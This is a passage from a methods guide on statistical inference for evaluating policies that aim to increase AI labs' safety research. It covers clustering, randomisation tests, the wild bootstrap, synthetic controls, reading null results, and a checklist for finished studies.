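Papers from the same lab can still be correlated after adding lab fixed effects, because a change of director, for example, affects only later papers, and perhaps some teams more than others. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) recommend also using clustered standard errors, which allow for any pattern of correlation within a group.

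Their own example concerns minimum wages and teenage employment, with 1.5 million observations from the 50 American states and Washington, DC. The estimated effect was 5.3 standard errors from zero without clustering and only 1.4 with clustering by state. They also added invented laws to the data, with randomly chosen states and dates. Without clustering, these laws appeared to affect employment in over 60 per cent of tests, instead of the expected 5 per cent. With ordinary clustering by state, the figure was 8 to 10 per cent.

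A team should never cluster standard errors at a finer level than the level at which the treatment varies. If a rule applies to companies, the team should cluster by company, even if its data cover hundreds of research groups. A grant lottery largely avoids the problem of having few clusters because each applicant has a separate draw.

### Why clustered standard errors fail with few treated labs

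Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many treated labs and many untreated ones. When only one lab is treated, the regression fits that lab's average change exactly, which leaves no error for estimating how much the lab would have varied anyway. The formula then treats the change as if none of it were due to chance. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

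Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated studies with 100 untreated units and a treatment that had no effect. A test that should give a false positive 5 per cent of the time gave one 84 per cent of the time with one treated unit, 35 per cent with two and 15 per cent with five. Adding untreated units does not correct this.

Suppose a rule covers two of ten labs. The two regulated labs' annual output of safety papers rises by 12 and 9, while the others' changes by −3, −1, 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 10. The difference between the two groups' average changes is 8.6 papers. Before small-sample corrections, the usual clustered formula gives a standard error of 1.7 and a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 11.9. The interval is narrow mainly because the two regulated labs happened to change by similar amounts. If regulated labs vary as much as unregulated ones, the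 standard error is about 3.

### Reassigning the rule among labs

A randomisation test avoids the formula. The team pretends that the rule covered a different pair of labs, recalculates the gap, and repeats this for every possible pair. The ten labs in the example form 45 pairs, and two of these give a gap of at least 8.6 papers: the real pair, and the lab that gained 12 together with the unregulated lab that gained 10. The p-value is therefore 2 / 45, or 0.044.

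To get an interval, the team subtracts various possible effects from the two regulated labs' figures and repeats the test for each. The test does not reject effects between 2 and 15.5 papers at the 5 per cent level. The rule probably increased safety research, but the size of the increase is much less certain than the clustered formula implied.

The number of possible assignments limits how small the p-value can be:

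| Labs | Treated | Possible assignments | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 2 | 45 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |

With one treated lab among ten, no effect, however large, could be significant at the 5 per cent level. Hagemann (2018), in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small*, reports that a related test performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated groups, provided each group is large. Where exposure differs by degree among labs, as with the AI laws, the team can shuffle the exposure scores among them.

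Randomisation tests assume that the labs are interchangeable, which is doubtful when a rule targets the largest developers. Differences in size alone can break this assumption. If 10 per cent of a lab's papers are about safety, chance moves that share by about 7 percentage points a year at a lab with 20 papers and by about 1 point at a lab with 500. A small treated lab compared with large ones will therefore often seem to respond when it has not. Alvarez and colleagues describe a correction that rescales each lab's variation by its size, but it needs many untreated labs.

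The test's null hypothesis is that the rule had no effect on any lab. A rule that raised output at some labs and lowered it equally at others could therefore produce a significant result, even though its average effect was zero.

### The wild bootstrap

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for most clustered studies. Researchers using this method fit the regression as if the rule had no effect and save the errors. They then create thousands of artificial datasets by randomly keeping or reversing the signs of each lab's errors as a group, and check how often these datasets produce a test statistic as large as the real one.

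With very few treated labs, a wild bootstrap that assumes no effect hardly ever finds one. Any real effect ends up in the treated labs' errors, so the artificial datasets contain gaps about as large as the real one. Alvarez and colleagues show that, with many untreated labs, the method comes close to a test that reverses signs for the treated labs only. With two treated labs, that test can only give p-values of 0.5 or 1, and it needs at least six to find an effect at the 5 per cent level. If clustered standard errors show a highly significant effect and the wild bootstrap shows none, probably too few labs were treated.

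Studies that use funding windfalls as an instrument need a different version of the wild bootstrap. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2021) develops one that works with a few large groups if the instrument strongly predicts funding in at least one of them.

### A single treated lab

If only one lab changed its policy, the team can compare it with a synthetic control made from other labs. Repeating the analysis for each of those labs shows whether the treated lab's gap from its synthetic control is unusually large, but with nine comparison labs the smallest possible p-value is again 0.10.

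The lab's earlier quarters can also serve as comparisons. If the gap in the quarter after the change is larger than in all 24 quarters before it, the p-value is 1 / 25, or 0.04. This p-value is valid only if a gap of any given size was equally likely in every quarter, which is hard to defend when safety research is growing quickly. The earlier gaps may also be too small because the team chose the weights to fit those quarters. To avoid this, Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu estimate the weights from all 25 quarters, assuming the change had no effect.

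DeepMind would be especially hard to match because it published more than twice as many papers as Microsoft, the next largest of the five companies, and no weighted average of smaller labs can equal its output. The team would have to compare growth rates or safety shares instead of paper counts.

*Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers another approach for a few dissimilar groups, such as labs. Researchers assume a limit on how much more variable the treated lab is than the others. They can then report how much more variable it would have to be for the result to lose statistical significance.

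All these methods replace missing information with assumptions. Alvarez and colleagues suggest reporting the p-value from every method whose assumptions are believable, and treating the largest as the cautious answer. That comparison should exclude any method that can't reject the null hypothesis with so few labs.

### Smaller labs, research teams and confidential data

If each paper counts equally, the large labs determine a study's result even when it includes many small ones. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that a sample with five large groups and 15 tiny ones effectively has five groups. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) drew on a list of 35 labs, including small organisations such as Apart Research, FAR.AI and Redwood Research. Many of these small organisations do little besides safety research, so they can do more or less of it but can hardly shift towards it.

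Universities provide many more independent groups. The six universities in Strauss and colleagues' data published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the five companies, even after dividing credit. But ethics and bias are far more prominent in the universities' work, while the companies concentrate on alignment and testing. A government could use a precise estimate for universities to answer a question about academic grants, but the same estimate might be a poor guide to how OpenAI would respond to a rule.

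Comparing research teams within a company helps only if the treatment differs between them, for example if some teams receive extra computing power for safety experiments. The comparison then measures how the company divides its work, and safety research that has only moved from one team to another can look like an increase.

Confidential records of staff time, computing power and unpublished projects would let a study measure what labs do rather than what they publish. Publications can be very sparse. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI over two and a half years, an average of fewer than three per company per quarter. Better records would reduce the noise from such small counts but would not increase the number of labs. With r at 0.05, removing all random variation between papers would cut the standard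 error by 41 per cent if each lab had ten papers, but by only 3 per cent if each had 305.

Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to company data, with limited samples for academics, fuller access for auditors who sign confidentiality agreements, and legal powers for regulators. Their proposal covers records of how deployed AI systems behave, but research records could be shared the same way. They also note that companies typically require academic partners to get approval before publishing. If companies can block unwelcome findings, the published studies will be a biased selection, so the team should secure the right to publish before it sees any data.

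### Reading a null result

"No significant effect" can mean that a policy did nothing or that the study could not have detected its effect. To tell which, readers need to know the smallest effect the study could reliably have detected. For the Alignment Project's first round, this was at least 28 percentage points. When ten labs are split into two groups and compared, the smallest reliably detectable effect is about 3.2 times the standard error, compared with 2.8 times for large samples.

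The next step is to compare that figure with an effect that would matter. Suppose a funder spends $1 million per lab and could get extra safety papers elsewhere for $200,000 each. The programme is worthwhile only if it adds at least five papers per lab. Here are three possible results, again with ten labs:

| Estimated extra papers | Standard error | 95 per cent interval | Smallest detectable effect | What the funder can conclude |
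|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | −4.9 to 8.9 | 9.6 | Very little; both zero and five are plausible |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.8 to 2.8 | 3.2 | The programme is not worth its cost |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 to 5.3 | 3.2 | It has an effect, but probably too small a one |

Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the second is a reason to end the programme. The third is significant but still disappointing.

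The team should calculate the smallest detectable effect from the study's standard error, not from the estimated effect. A calculation based on the estimated effect only restates the p-value, so every insignificant result will seem to come from an underpowered study.

Weak studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With a standard error of 3 papers, only estimates of 6.9 papers or more are significantly above zero. If the true effect is 3 papers, any such study that reports a significant increase will overestimate the effect by a factor of more than two.

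### A checklist for a finished study

| | Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcome | The report gives a safety share without separate results for safety and capabilities |
| 2 | Definition | The effect changes sign when RLHF moves to another category |
| 3 | Publication | The increase begins when a lab changes what it publishes |
| 4 | Labels | The authors give one accuracy figure for all labs and years |
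| 5 | Source of variation | The funder chose labs that were already expanding |
| 6 | Earlier trends | The gap was widening before the policy |
| 7 | Other events | A major model release or funding surge falls in the same window |
| 8 | Displacement | The treated labs hired their new staff from the comparison labs |
| 9 | Clustering | The authors report the number of papers but not the number of labs |
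| 10 | Few treated labs | The result is significant only with ordinary clustered standard errors |
| 11 | Influence | The effect disappears when the authors leave out one lab |
| 12 | Null results | The authors conclude "no effect" without giving the smallest effect they could detect |
| 13 | Duration | The data end when the grant or rule does |
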